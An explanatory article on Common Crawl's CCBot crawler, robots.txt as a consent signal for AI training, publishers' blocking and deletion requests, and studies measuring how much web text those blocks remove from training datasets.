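# Publishers blocking Common Crawl's crawler, and the dispute over robots.txt as consent

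## How Common Crawl collects pages and how a site can refuse

Common Crawl is a US nonprofit that copies web pages in bulk. Its crawler, CCBot, is a program that fetches pages automatically and follows links from one to the next. About once a month, Common Crawl publishes the pages CCBot has gathered, and anyone can download them for free. For years, most users of this archive were researchers. Since about 2020, developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have relied on it for much of their training text. Many publishers object to that use, and from 2023 a growing number of them used a small text file called robots.txt to tell CCBot not to crawl their sites. CCBot is now among the crawlers that news sites block most often, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026).

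Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007. He had earlier co-founded Applied Semantics, an advertising technology company that Google bought in 2003, and worked at Google until 2007. In a later interview about another of his companies, Elbaz said he had begun to worry that the amount of data Google held would make it "a monopoly of innovation". In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla study that draws on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, Baack (2024) sees the same motive behind the nonprofit, whose free archive would let small companies and academics do work that otherwise took the resources of a search engine.

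The archive holds more than 10 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) collected since 2008, according to Common Crawl's *About* page, and over 300 billion pages, according to its homepage. The August 2026 crawl took two weeks and collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. Crawls used to be larger, with three to five billion addresses a month from 2017 to 2023, according to Baack. Even so, the organisation's main crawl engineer told Baack that the archive covers a "very, very small" part of the web.

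For most of its history, Common Crawl ran on little money. *Financing Common Crawl*, a blog post based on tax filings, reports that the Elbaz Family Foundation gave about $4 million between 2007 and 2022, Microsoft gave $155,000, and nobody else gave anything. In 2023, by contrast, contributions came to $1,297,751, according to Common Crawl's tax return for that year, *Form 990-PF*. The Elbaz foundation gave $500,000, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave $250,000 each. Smaller sums came from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ($100,000) and the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit ($25,000).

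Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director since 2023, calls the AI companies' donations "a small fraction of our overall operating needs" in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), and adds that no donor has any control over what Common Crawl collects, publishes or removes. The phrase "small fraction" is hard to reconcile with the 2023 return, in which gifts from OpenAI and Anthropic made up 39% of contributions and total spending was only about $600,000, excluding the storage that Amazon donates. The description may fit later years better, since the staff has grown to about 18 people.

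### From a news article to a training dataset

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, does not try to copy whole sites, so it may or may not collect a given newspaper article. Common Crawl keeps a database of candidate addresses, about 25 billion in August 2023, and selects from it mainly by harmonic centrality, a score that measures how easily one can reach a web domain by following links. Every other domain adds to the score one divided by the number of links on the shortest path from it, so a domain that links directly adds 1 and a domain two links away adds one half. A national newspaper scores high because so many sites link to it, and Common Crawl takes more pages from domains with higher scores.

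If the article is on the list, CCBot first reads the newspaper's robots.txt file and continues only if the rules allow it. It then requests the page much as a browser would, identifying itself to the server as CCBot/2.0. By default, it waits a few seconds before requesting anything else from the same site, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. CCBot does not log in to websites or run a page's scripts, the small programs that a browser executes after the page arrives. The copy therefore lacks text that a script would have loaded and includes text that a script would have hidden.

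Common Crawl stores the server's response in a WARC file, an archive format that libraries also use. The August 2026 crawl fills 100,000 of these files, with about 21,000 pages in each. Common Crawl also derives a second set of files from them, containing only the plain text of each page, for people who work on language. It published the August crawl on Amazon's servers four days after CCBot finished. Common Crawl adds new WARC files every month, and the published ones are meant to stay unchanged.

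Few developers train a model on this raw material, which is full of menus, error messages, duplicates, spam and pornography. Common Crawl deliberately leaves most of it in. Its director told Baack that someone who wants to measure hate speech in a country needs data that includes it, and that sorting content is up to the user. To filter the data, developers typically keep only certain languages, drop pages or lines that break simple rules, and remove repeated text. Some also train a classifier to keep pages that resemble a collection they trust, such as Wikipedia.

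Three of the resulting datasets are C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Google's researchers made C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) from the single crawl of April 2019 and trained the T5 models on it. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and threw out every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, which also removed harmless pages by and about gay and transgender people. RefinedWeb, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published in 2023 for its Falcon models, also comes entirely from Common Crawl. The institute removed duplicates and used a blocklist of 4.6 million web addresses to keep out adult content. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, contains about three trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Most of it is filtered Common Crawl, and the rest comes from academic papers, computer code, books and other collections. Such filters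 tend to keep news articles written in complete English sentences.

Once a dataset is public, other developers can use it without downloading anything from the archive itself. Baack examined 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 were trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl. Most of the developers used a version that someone else had filtered.

The best-known case is GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI developed the original ChatGPT. Filtered Common Crawl made up 60% of its training mix, a figure that The New York Times cited in its lawsuit against OpenAI, as Tobitt notes. Common Crawl briefly advertised a higher number on its homepage, 82% of the "raw tokens". That was its share of all the text OpenAI had assembled. During training, OpenAI drew on its smaller collections more often than their size warranted because it thought them better,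 which reduced Common Crawl's share of the text the model processed to 60%. OpenAI gave no information about the training data of GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, so both figures are weak evidence of the archive's weight in later models.

### How robots.txt works

A site turns CCBot away with a robots.txt file, a method older than Common Crawl. In 1994, when crawlers were overwhelming his website, the webmaster Martijn Koster proposed that sites post instructions for crawlers in a standard place. Search engines adopted the idea, and it worked as an informal convention for more than 20 years, according to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a paper for a workshop of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster et al., 2022) then set out the rules as a formal IETF standard, RFC 9309.

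The file sits at the top level of the site, at the address /robots.txt. Its rules are arranged in groups, each of which begins with one or more "User-agent" lines that name a crawler, followed by "Allow" or "Disallow" lines that give a path on the site. A crawler follows the group that names it, regardless of capitalization, or the group marked with an asterisk if none does. If the file has neither, the whole site is open to that crawler. When two rules in a group match the same page, the one with the longer path applies, so a site can close a directory but open a single page inside it. If a server error prevents the crawler from reading the file, the crawler must treat the entire site as closed for the time being.

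These rules bind only crawlers that choose to follow the standard. Koster and his co-authors write that crawlers "are requested to honor" them, and add, "These rules are not a form of access authorization." They advise sites that want to control access to use a proper security measure, such as a password, and point out that listing a private directory in robots.txt lets anyone discover that it exists. The statement about authorization comes up again in the dispute over whether robots.txt can express consent.

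A short file shows how the rules work together. Suppose the newspaper wants to keep out GPTBot, the crawler with which OpenAI collects training data, and CCBot as well, while everyone else may read everything except unfinished drafts:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first group applies to GPTBot. Its single slash matches every path on the site, so GPTBot may not fetch anything. The second group fully blocks CCBot in the same way, with the two lines that Common Crawl tells site owners to use. No group names the search engine's crawler, so it follows the rules under the asterisk and may fetch any page outside the drafts directory.

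A crawler with its own group in robots.txt obeys only that group and ignores the asterisk group. If the newspaper changed CCBot's rule to block only a directory of photographs, CCBot could crawl the drafts, even though the asterisk group blocks them.

If the newspaper deletes only the two CCBot lines, CCBot will find no group with its name on its next visit and will follow the asterisk group, as the search engine does. The article is not a draft, so CCBot copies it. Common Crawl stores the copy in a WARC file and publishes it with the rest of the month's crawl. OpenAI can then download that file from Amazon's servers, or get a filtered dataset that someone else has made from it, and train on the article without GPTBot ever visiting the newspaper. Nobody has broken a rule in the file, since the first group only bars GPTBot from fetching pages and doesn't cover what OpenAI does with text it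 gets elsewhere. A publisher that wants to keep its articles from OpenAI therefore has to block CCBot too, along with any other crawler whose operator passes its copies on.

### What a block leaves open

Blocking CCBot in robots.txt prevents only future copying. CCBot rereads the file from time to time and stops fetching pages from the site once it has seen the new rule. Articles it copied earlier remain in the WARC files Common Crawl has already published, in the copies others have downloaded, and in the datasets they have made. C4 still consists of pages from April 2019, whatever rules the sites in it have adopted since. Publishers can also send Common Crawl a legal request, and Common Crawl (2025) now lists these requests in a public registry because many users of the archive did not know about them. Removing old pages from the archive is harder because Common Crawl does not edit its WARC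 files.

The block also works only if the crawler obeys robots.txt. Skrenta states that CCBot has done so for more than a decade. Other crawlers may ignore the file, which can't stop them, and some may falsely identify themselves as CCBot. Common Crawl now runs CCBot from published IP addresses, so an administrator who sees the name in the server logs can check whether the visitor was genuine. To enforce a refusal, an administrator has to set the server not to send the page.

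Finally, a robots.txt rule can specify a crawler and a path, but not a purpose. This hardly matters for GPTBot, which OpenAI runs to collect training data, but CCBot gathers pages for anyone to download. An editor who blocks CCBot only to prevent commercial AI training also keeps the newspaper's future articles from linguists, economists who study companies through their websites, and anyone who wants to measure how much hate speech a country's web contains. By Common Crawl's count, more than 12,000 research papers have cited the archive. The crawl engineer told Baack, however, that AI developers have become its largest group of users.

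## The New York Times and other publishers block CCBot and ask for deletion

Since 2023, hundreds of news sites have used robots.txt to tell CCBot to stop copying their pages. Fewer publishers have asked Common Crawl, usually by letter, to delete the copies it already has, and many of those copies have stayed in the archive.

### The blocking wave, 2023 to 2026

On August 7, 2023, OpenAI released GPTBot and published instructions for blocking it. Google followed on September 28 with Google-Extended, a name that sites can block to refuse AI training while staying in Google's search results. Sites had been able to block CCBot for years, but many did so only then, as they went through the list of crawlers that collect data for AI. By late 2023, Amazon, Vimeo and The New Yorker were also blocking CCBot, according to Best of AI's *The New York Times got its content removed*, a summary of a Business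 Insider report.

Publishers gave mostly financial reasons for blocking. The Times wanted AI companies to pay for training on its work, as Richard Fletcher notes in the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* (2024). Others worried that chatbots would attribute invented statements to them or answer readers' questions without sending anyone to their sites. Harry Clarkson-Bennett of The Telegraph later said that publishers block the bots because "there's almost no value exchange". Some also block to gain leverage in licensing talks, since AI companies have little reason to pay for text they can take for free. Press Gazette found that Politico left its site open but Business Insider blocked GPTBot, even though both belong to Axel Springer, which had a deal with OpenAI.

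Estimates of how many news publishers block crawlers depend on which publishers are counted. Fletcher took the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries and checked their old robots.txt files in the Internet Archive. The journalist Ben Welsh checks more than 1,100 news sites every day, about three quarters of them American, and FlowingData (2023) published an early result. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, used 3,369 sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable.

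Three newer counts run into 2026. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites* (Tobitt, 2026) uses data from BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* to report on the largest British and American sites. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, covers about 500 publishers. For *The AI Crawler Block Index*, the scraping company HasData went through Welsh's list twice in 2026.

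| Date | Source | News sites counted | Block at least one AI crawler | Block CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Welsh, in FlowingData | 1,147 | 46% | not given |
| December 2023 | Reuters Institute | 15 in each of ten countries | 48% (OpenAI's crawlers only) | not given |
| Early 2024 | Welsh, in Reuters Institute | 1,156 | about 50% (OpenAI's only) | about 40% |
| February 2024 | Tobitt | 106 of the largest, UK and US | 58% | not given |
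| May 2025 | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | 3,369 rated reliable | nearly 60% | 40–50% |
| January 2026 | BuzzStream | almost 100 of the largest, UK and US | 79% | 75% |
| July 2026 | HasData | 1,148 (Welsh's list) | 56% | not given |
| September 2026 | HasData | the same 1,148 | 53% | not given |
| 2026 | IPTC | about 500 | 49% | 41% |

The 79% figure therefore describes the biggest sites in two countries, and 50% to 60% is more accurate for news publishers in general. Blocking rates vary widely by country. At the end of 2023, 79% of the leading American sites blocked OpenAI, compared with 20% in Mexico and Poland. Newspapers and magazines blocked more often (57%) than outlets that had always been online (31%). Blocking grew fastest early on. Among the sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues followed, only 23% blocked any AI crawler in September 2023.

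Publishers now appear to block CCBot more often than OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. Early in 2024, Welsh found more sites blocking OpenAI than Common Crawl, but BuzzStream later reported blocking rates of 75% for CCBot and 62% for GPTBot. The IPTC also found CCBot blocked more often, by a smaller margin. One likely reason is that OpenAI can offer publishers a licensing deal or a link in ChatGPT, while CCBot brings them neither money nor readers.

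The small decline between July and September 2026 probably doesn't mean that publishers relented. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites, had been adding AI rules to some customers' robots.txt files and withdrew them in September. HasData also found that the share of publishers whose servers returned a page to visitors who identified themselves as GPTBot fell from 54% in July to 47% in September.

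### Whether blocking costs a publisher readers

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, followed 30 large news sites, about 80% of which blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. They estimated that total visits fell by 23% after the block, and press reports have cited this figure as the loss for publishers who block AI crawlers. Since total visits may include visits by bots, they repeated the analysis with the browsing records of American households and found a 14% fall in visits by people.

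Visits to news sites rise and fall with the season and the news, so a fall after a block may have another cause. To account for this, Zhao and Berman used staggered difference-in-differences, which relies on publishers having blocked in different months. For publishers that blocked in a given month, they calculated how much visits had changed since the month before the block. They then subtracted the change over the same period at publishers that had not yet blocked but later did. They left out sites that never blocked, since these may differ from the others in too many ways.

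The result measures the effect of the block only if visits to both groups would have moved in parallel without it. This assumption can't be tested directly, but visits to the two groups did move together in the months before the blocks, which supports it. Publishers who expected to lose readers may still have blocked sooner than the rest.

In the same paper, Zhao and Berman extended the household analysis to 500 publishers and found that visits fell by about 9% at the largest sites but rose by about 60% at mid-sized ones. A robots.txt block seems unlikely to bring in that many readers, so the method may be measuring something other than the block's effect.

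The paper's April 2026 revision, retitled *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, reduced the estimate to about 7% of weekly visits. The effect appeared within six weeks of the block and was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. The new version uses three separate traffic datasets and adds a check for other robots.txt changes made at the same time. None of the publishers had changed their rules for search engines, which could also have explained the effect.

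The revised estimate is better supported than the 23% figure, but it is weak evidence about CCBot because it measures what happens after a site blocks OpenAI's crawlers. Zhao and Berman suggest that such a site appears less often in chatbots' answers and so loses some of its audience. CCBot doesn't fetch pages to answer users' questions, so a publisher that blocked only CCBot would have less reason to expect a loss.

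### The Times's notice

The New York Times wrote to Common Crawl in July 2023, before GPTBot was announced, and asked it to remove the Times content it had collected. In August the newspaper changed its terms of service to forbid using its work to train AI.

The Times also blocked CCBot in robots.txt, but neither side has given a date. In *Questions on News Common Crawl data*, an August 2025 thread on Common Crawl's public forum, Zhang (2025) asked about researchers who had extracted Times articles from the archive for a paper. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl replied that CCBot used to crawl the Times and that "at some point, the NYT blocked us in robots.txt". According to Best of AI, Common Crawl had agreed by November 2023 to collect no more Times pages.

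That November, the Times stated publicly that Common Crawl had complied with its removal request. A month later, the Times sued OpenAI, and in its complaint it counted "at least 16 million unique records" from the Times in Common Crawl. The number suggests how much there was to delete, but it is not evidence that the deletion had failed, because the suit was about text that OpenAI had used years earlier.

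Lindahl's forum post is better evidence. He ended it with the advice "that you not use any of the NYT data in our crawl", which would have been unnecessary if Common Crawl had deleted the data two years earlier.

### The Atlantic's investigation and Common Crawl's reply

Alex Reisner examined the archive for an investigation that The Atlantic published on November 4, 2025, and found many Times articles still in it. He also checked when the stored files were last modified, and no file with page content appeared to have changed since 2016. This second check is stronger because it covers all publishers at once. The Times and the Danish publishers made their requests in 2023 and 2024, and Common Crawl would have had to change or replace a WARC file to remove an article from it.

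In a reply published the same day, Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, largely confirmed this finding. He wrote that Common Crawl can't edit WARC files after publication "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl filters the publisher's addresses out of later crawls and makes the old pages "inaccessible through our public tools and indices", but the old copies stay in the files.

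A WARC file can be rewritten without a particular page, so "can't" may be too strong. But a large newspaper's pages are spread across a great many files, and Common Crawl's index records the exact position of every page in its file. Each rewritten file would need new index entries and would no longer match the version people had relied on. The obstacle seems to be the work involved and the wish to keep a stable archive, more than the file format.

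Reisner also found that the search page on Common Crawl's website, where publishers can look up their own domains, returned "no captures" for the Times and more than 1,000 other domains, for crawls that did contain their articles. Skrenta answered that the search tools exist to find pages efficiently, and that an empty result reflects "how indices are generated, not what is stored internally". This is technically correct, but a publisher without programmers has no other easy way to check whether its articles are gone, and would naturally take "no captures" to mean that they are. AI developers who download whole crawls get the articles without using the search page.

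The Danish case is harder to explain. The Rights Alliance, which enforces copyright for Danish media companies, had reported that Common Crawl would stop copying its members' sites and review the existing datasets for removal. It made its request in July 2024, and in December Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that about 50% of the content had been removed, according to Digital Applied (2026). If no content file had changed since 2016, the percentage can't refer to the files. It may refer to entries in the index, but Skrenta's reply doesn't explain it. He wrote that no one at Common Crawl "has ever claimed this work was instantaneous or complete". The lawyer didn't claim that the removal was complete, but the 50% figure does suggest that half of the articles were gone and that the rest would follow.

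Reisner also reported that the archive contains many articles that readers normally have to pay for, which can happen when a site sends the full text and relies on the browser to hide it. Skrenta denies that CCBot goes behind paywalls, and points out that it doesn't log in to any site or try to evade restrictions. He had offered another explanation in the forum thread that Zhang began: publishers often leave an article open for the first 7 to 30 days to attract search engines, and CCBot sometimes arrives in that period.

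Common Crawl was also reported that month to have removed 2 million Dutch news articles, which seems to contradict all this. Digital Applied credits the removal to BREIN, a Dutch foundation that enforces copyright. Both accounts could be true if the articles were "removed" in Skrenta's sense, meaning that they vanished from the index but remained in the files. Common Crawl could also have rewritten or withdrawn some files after Reisner looked, but then its director's statement that the files can't be edited would be wrong. The first explanation fits better with what Common Crawl has said about its methods. Someone could settle the matter by downloading an old crawl again and looking for the Dutch articles.

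The Rights Alliance also pursues datasets that others have made from the archive. It counted almost 200,000 downloads of one of them, C4, from a single platform in two months.

### The opt-out registry and the letters of 2026

Common Crawl opened its public registry of legal requests on September 17, 2025, some weeks before the investigation appeared. It gave transparency as the reason, but a month earlier Skrenta had described the coming registry on the forum as a list of sites to leave out of training datasets "to avoid complaints from potentially litigious publishers".

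The list now includes the BBC, The Guardian, the Financial Times, The Washington Post, Reuters and Le Monde. Tobitt reported in June 2026 that a single entry from the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, covers more than 900 news websites. Being listed does not remove a publisher's old articles from the archive, and whoever downloads the files still decides whether to use them.

The News/Media Alliance objected to this in a letter dated April 29, 2026. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that CNN, NBC and USA Today were among the 20 publishers that used the letter to opt out. Playwire's *Common Crawl Is an AI Training Pipeline* reports the alliance's complaints that the registry is hard to find, gives AI developers no instruction and has no means of enforcement.

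In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the News/Media Alliance demands that Common Crawl delete a publisher's content on request and forbid AI uses of the archive in its terms of use. The alliance also wants Common Crawl to warn on the registry that unauthorized use of the listed content breaches those terms, and to state on its website that it doesn't own the pages and can't license them. On request, Common Crawl would also add a publisher's licensing contact to the registry, so that a developer who wants the articles knows whom to pay.

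Most of these demands would be easy for Common Crawl to meet, because they change only the text on its website, not the files. The warning would come close to the registry that Skrenta described on the forum. A ban on AI uses would be a much bigger step for an organisation whose largest group of users is AI developers. Common Crawl would also have to decide whether the ban covered academic research on language models.

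Digital Content Next, a trade body whose members include the Times, the Associated Press, Bloomberg and NPR, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter dated June 3, 2026. Its lawyers told Common Crawl to immediately stop "scraping, retaining, or sharing" its members' protected content and to remove that content from its datasets. They accused Common Crawl of copyright infringement, both for copying the articles and for supplying them to AI companies.

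The lawyers also wrote that Common Crawl had in some cases confirmed it was following a publisher's instructions, then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. They are considering whether such statements amount to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation, a claim that doesn't depend on copyright. Common Crawl's messages to publishers, like the one about the 50%, would be important evidence for that claim.

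Skrenta declined to comment on the letter when Tobitt asked. That week he wrote on Common Crawl's forum that the organisation was helping to develop open standards that site owners can use to state whether AI developers may use their pages.

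## How much training data the blocks closed off

Counts of news sites that block AI crawlers treat a national newspaper and a local weekly equally, although the newspaper may have supplied far more text to a training dataset. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, July 2024) was the first large study to measure the blocks in tokens. The researchers belong to the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that traces where AI training data comes from.

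### How "Consent in Crisis" measured the blocks

The researchers used C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three datasets built from Common Crawl. Each contains text from 16 to 45 million web domains, so they drew two samples, about 14,000 domains in all. For the head sample, they took the 2,000 domains that supply the most tokens to each dataset and removed duplicates, leaving 3,950. For the random sample, they drew 10,000 from the 10.1 million domains that occur in all three datasets. The random sample may lean towards better-known sites, since a domain had to pass three sets of filters to be included.

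They then used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, to download monthly copies of each domain's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. For the whole head sample and 2,000 of the random domains, paid annotators recorded what kind of site it was and whether it had advertisements or a paywall.

The main measure is the share of restricted tokens. A token counts as restricted if it comes from a domain whose robots.txt file fully blocks a crawler of at least one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Tokens from a site that blocks only some of its directories do not count as restricted. The researchers used a separate definition for terms of service, under which a token is restricted if the site's terms rule out crawling or AI use.

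### What they found for 2023 and 2024

In mid-2023, robots.txt restricted about 1% of all tokens in the three datasets. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7%. In the head sample it rose within a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the dataset, and reached at least 28% for C4. The rise began right after OpenAI and Google announced GPTBot and Google-Extended. Most of it came from sites that already had some rules for crawlers, such as one closing off a directory, and then added a full block.

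The figures are much higher for the head sample because large sites block more often. Among the top 2,000 domains of a dataset, 26.5% fully blocked at least one of the organisations, compared with 3.4% of the random sample. News sites account for much of the difference, since they make up half of the top domains but only 5% of the random ones. The restricted share of news sites' tokens in the head sample rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year.

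Terms of service covered far more text than robots.txt did. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use, but this number is much less certain than the one for robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues give 43% for C4 in their table of estimates, with a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 58%, compared with 3.5% to 6.5% for robots.txt.

The labelling of the terms adds further uncertainty. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the pages into categories, and its labels on crawling and AI matched the researchers' own in 89% of cases. The researchers had labelled 100 sites by hand and reworded the model's instructions until it agreed well enough with those same labels, so GPT-4o may have made more mistakes on pages outside that sample.

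The Wayback Machine also has gaps. It visits popular sites often but obscure ones rarely, so the researchers could have missed changes at small sites for months. They left out domains they could not retrieve. These gaps matter less for the head sample, whose sites are mostly well known.

The percentages are estimates of how much of C4 a crawler would have missed if it had returned to the same sites in April 2024 and obeyed every block. The blocks removed nothing from C4 itself, whose pages date from April 2019.

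Some image datasets are less stable because they list the addresses of images instead of storing them. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captions and image addresses drawn from Common Crawl. Users must download the images from the original sites, so a site can still withhold its images after the list is published. In a sample of 12.8 million entries, 9.8 million images were still available, though dead links may account for many of the missing ones. Two people labelled the terms of the 50 sites that supplied the most English-language entries. Of the entries from those sites, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping.

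### Why Common Crawl's own share is smaller

The 28% figure for C4's head sample covers tokens blocked to at least one of the seven organisations. OpenAI's crawlers were blocked from 25.9% of the tokens, Common Crawl's from 13.3%, Google's AI crawler from 9.8%, Meta's from 4.1%, and Google's search crawler from 1.0%. Anthropic's share is also 13.3%, probably because Anthropic promises to respect blocks on CCBot as well as on its own crawler.

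An invented corpus of 1,000 tokens shows how these shares fit together:

| Site | Tokens | Crawlers it fully blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 150 | GPTBot |
| Magazine | 50 | GPTBot, CCBot |
| Forum | 40 | GPTBot, CCBot |
| Recipe site | 30 | GPTBot, CCBot |
| Photography site | 20 | Google-Extended, CCBot |
| Encyclopedia | 400 | none |
| Online shop | 310 | none |

Five sites block at least one crawler. Together they hold 290 of the corpus's 1,000 tokens, so 29% of the corpus is restricted. These sites block GPTBot from 270 tokens (27%) but CCBot from only 140 (14%), because the newspaper, the largest of the five, allows CCBot. If Common Crawl crawled every site in the corpus again, it would lose 14% of the text. OpenAI could then download the newspaper's articles from Common Crawl, even though they count as restricted.

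Longpre and colleagues also report that Common Crawl was blocked in 83.4% of cases where a site blocked any of the organisations. The caption of a related chart indicates that this figure counts web domains, whereas the 13.3% counts tokens in C4's head sample. If the 83.4% also counted tokens, Common Crawl's share would be at least about 22%, because sites that block OpenAI hold 25.9% of the tokens. Most sites that blocked anyone also blocked Common Crawl, but some of the largest blocked OpenAI and not CCBot. Similarly, four of the five blocking sites in the invented corpus (80%) block CCBot but hold only 14% of the tokens.

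For a developer who gets web text from Common Crawl, 13.3% is therefore the better figure for the largest sites in C4. Across all of C4, the share closed to CCBot can't have been much above 5%, because that was the share closed to at least one of the seven crawlers.

### The forecast and later measurements

Longpre and colleagues projected the trend a year ahead with SARIMA, a statistical method that predicts each month's value from recent values, earlier forecasting errors and a repeating cycle. They predicted that another 2 to 4 percentage points of all tokens would be restricted by April 2025, bringing the total to roughly 7% to 11%. In the head sample, they predicted an increase of 7 to 11 percentage points.

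The method assumes that nothing new disrupts the trend. In the published version of the paper, Longpre and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption", since lawsuits or new company practices could change what sites do. A forecast made in early 2023, for example, would have missed the effect of the GPTBot announcement.

Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on the same datasets in April 2025. The closest comparison is *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025), which also counted tokens. Fan and colleagues took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational English pages from Common Crawl, and removed every page whose site blocked any of 11 AI-related crawlers, or all crawlers, in January 2025. The dataset shrank by 8%. This is within the predicted range but doesn't confirm the forecast, because their list included crawlers that Longpre and colleagues had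 not counted, such as those of ByteDance and Huawei, and FineWeb-Edu has a different mix of sites.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues applied blocks retroactively in the same way when they developed Apertus, an open Swiss language model. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the blocks removed a larger share of their English text than of their multilingual text. Sites blocked GPTBot more often than any other crawler.

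*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the million most visited websites in August and September 2025. Of these, 9.5% fully blocked CCBot and 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot. Popular sites again blocked more often, with 25.2% of the top thousand and 13.4% of the top hundred thousand blocking GPTBot. About 4% of the million blocked even Google's search crawler, so some of the sites that block CCBot probably block nearly every crawler.

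These figures are shares of sites, so they can't be used to test a forecast about tokens. They are also hard to compare with the 3.4% of random domains and 26.5% of top domains that had a block in April 2024, because the million most visited sites are a more select group than the random domains and a much broader one than the top domains. The difference between 3.4% and 9.5% may reflect growth in blocking, the choice of sites, or both.

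Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sampled FineWeb-Edu pages from the million most visited sites and found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that CCBot may no longer fetch. Fan and colleagues found only 8% in the same dataset, even for a longer list of crawlers, but they counted all sites, including the many small ones that block nobody. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also checked the address of each page, which catches sites that close only part of their content.

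In the most recent measurement, *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Only 0.70% of the German sites and 3.82% of the Czech ones opted out of AI training in any machine-readable or written form he looked for. Most of the Czech opt-outs came from one online-shop platform, which had recently begun adding a line refusing AI training to its customers' robots.txt files. That line doesn't disallow CCBot, so the shops' pages can still enter Common Crawl's archive. As in the earlier studies, opt-outs were more common among popular sites, and 31% of the German sites in the world's top 10,000 opted out.

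Lawenda also found that a common way of measuring opt-outs undercounts them. He had taken his lists of sites from recent Common Crawl data, which rarely include sites that block CCBot. To estimate the undercount, he drew 10,000 domains at random from the official Slovak registry. Of those that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list understated the rate by about a third. This problem affects C4 less because its pages date from 2019, before the wave of blocking. A similar study based on a 2026 crawl would leave out many of the sites that block CCBot.

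### Refusals by servers and hosting companies

All these studies are based on files that state a site's wishes, but a server can also refuse CCBot without any rule in robots.txt. In *Web Crawl Refusals*, Ansar, Sperotto and Holz (2025) looked for such refusals in Common Crawl's crawl of November and December 2023 by examining the error pages CCBot received from sites whose robots.txt allowed it. To separate deliberate refusals from ordinary faults, they wrote 147 text patterns that match messages such as Cloudflare's notice that a visitor has been blocked.

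About 800,000 sites, 1.68% of all sites in the crawl, explicitly refused CCBot. About 80% of these refused every request, so crawling more slowly would not have gained it access. The true number of sites that refused is probably higher, since a server can also refuse with a blank page or a generic error.

Probably few of the site owners chose to block CCBot themselves. ModSecurity, a firewall program for web servers, produced 70% of the refusals, and Newfold Digital, a group of hosting companies, hosted 92% of those sites. A single rule at one company therefore blocked CCBot from more than half a million sites. Many of them may be small, and Ansar and colleagues counted sites rather than tokens, so the 1.68% can't be added directly to the restricted share in "Consent in Crisis".

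The crawl also predates Cloudflare's tools for blocking AI crawlers. Lawenda notes that these blocks do not appear in the files he collected. Recent counts based on robots.txt therefore understate how much of the web is closed to CCBot, and nobody seems to have measured by how much.

### What the missing text does to datasets and models

Fan and colleagues then tested whether a model performs worse when its developer respects the blocks, and they call the difference the data compliance gap. They trained one model on the full FineWeb-Edu and another on the version without blocked sites. Both had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and trained on 100 billion tokens, so other text replaced the blocked sites' text in the second model's training data.

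On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the one trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8%. The researchers then also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they blocked crawlers. This cut about another 4% of the tokens, and the model trained on what remained averaged 42.6%. For models of this size, losing nearly all major news sites made no visible difference to general knowledge.

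One reason may be that the articles also appear on other sites. In the full dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of 50 words with a page from The New York Times. With all blocked sites removed, 0.267% still did. Many of these documents came from blogs and other sites that had republished Times articles without blocking any crawler. A robots.txt file covers only the publisher's own domain, so about three quarters of the overlap remained.

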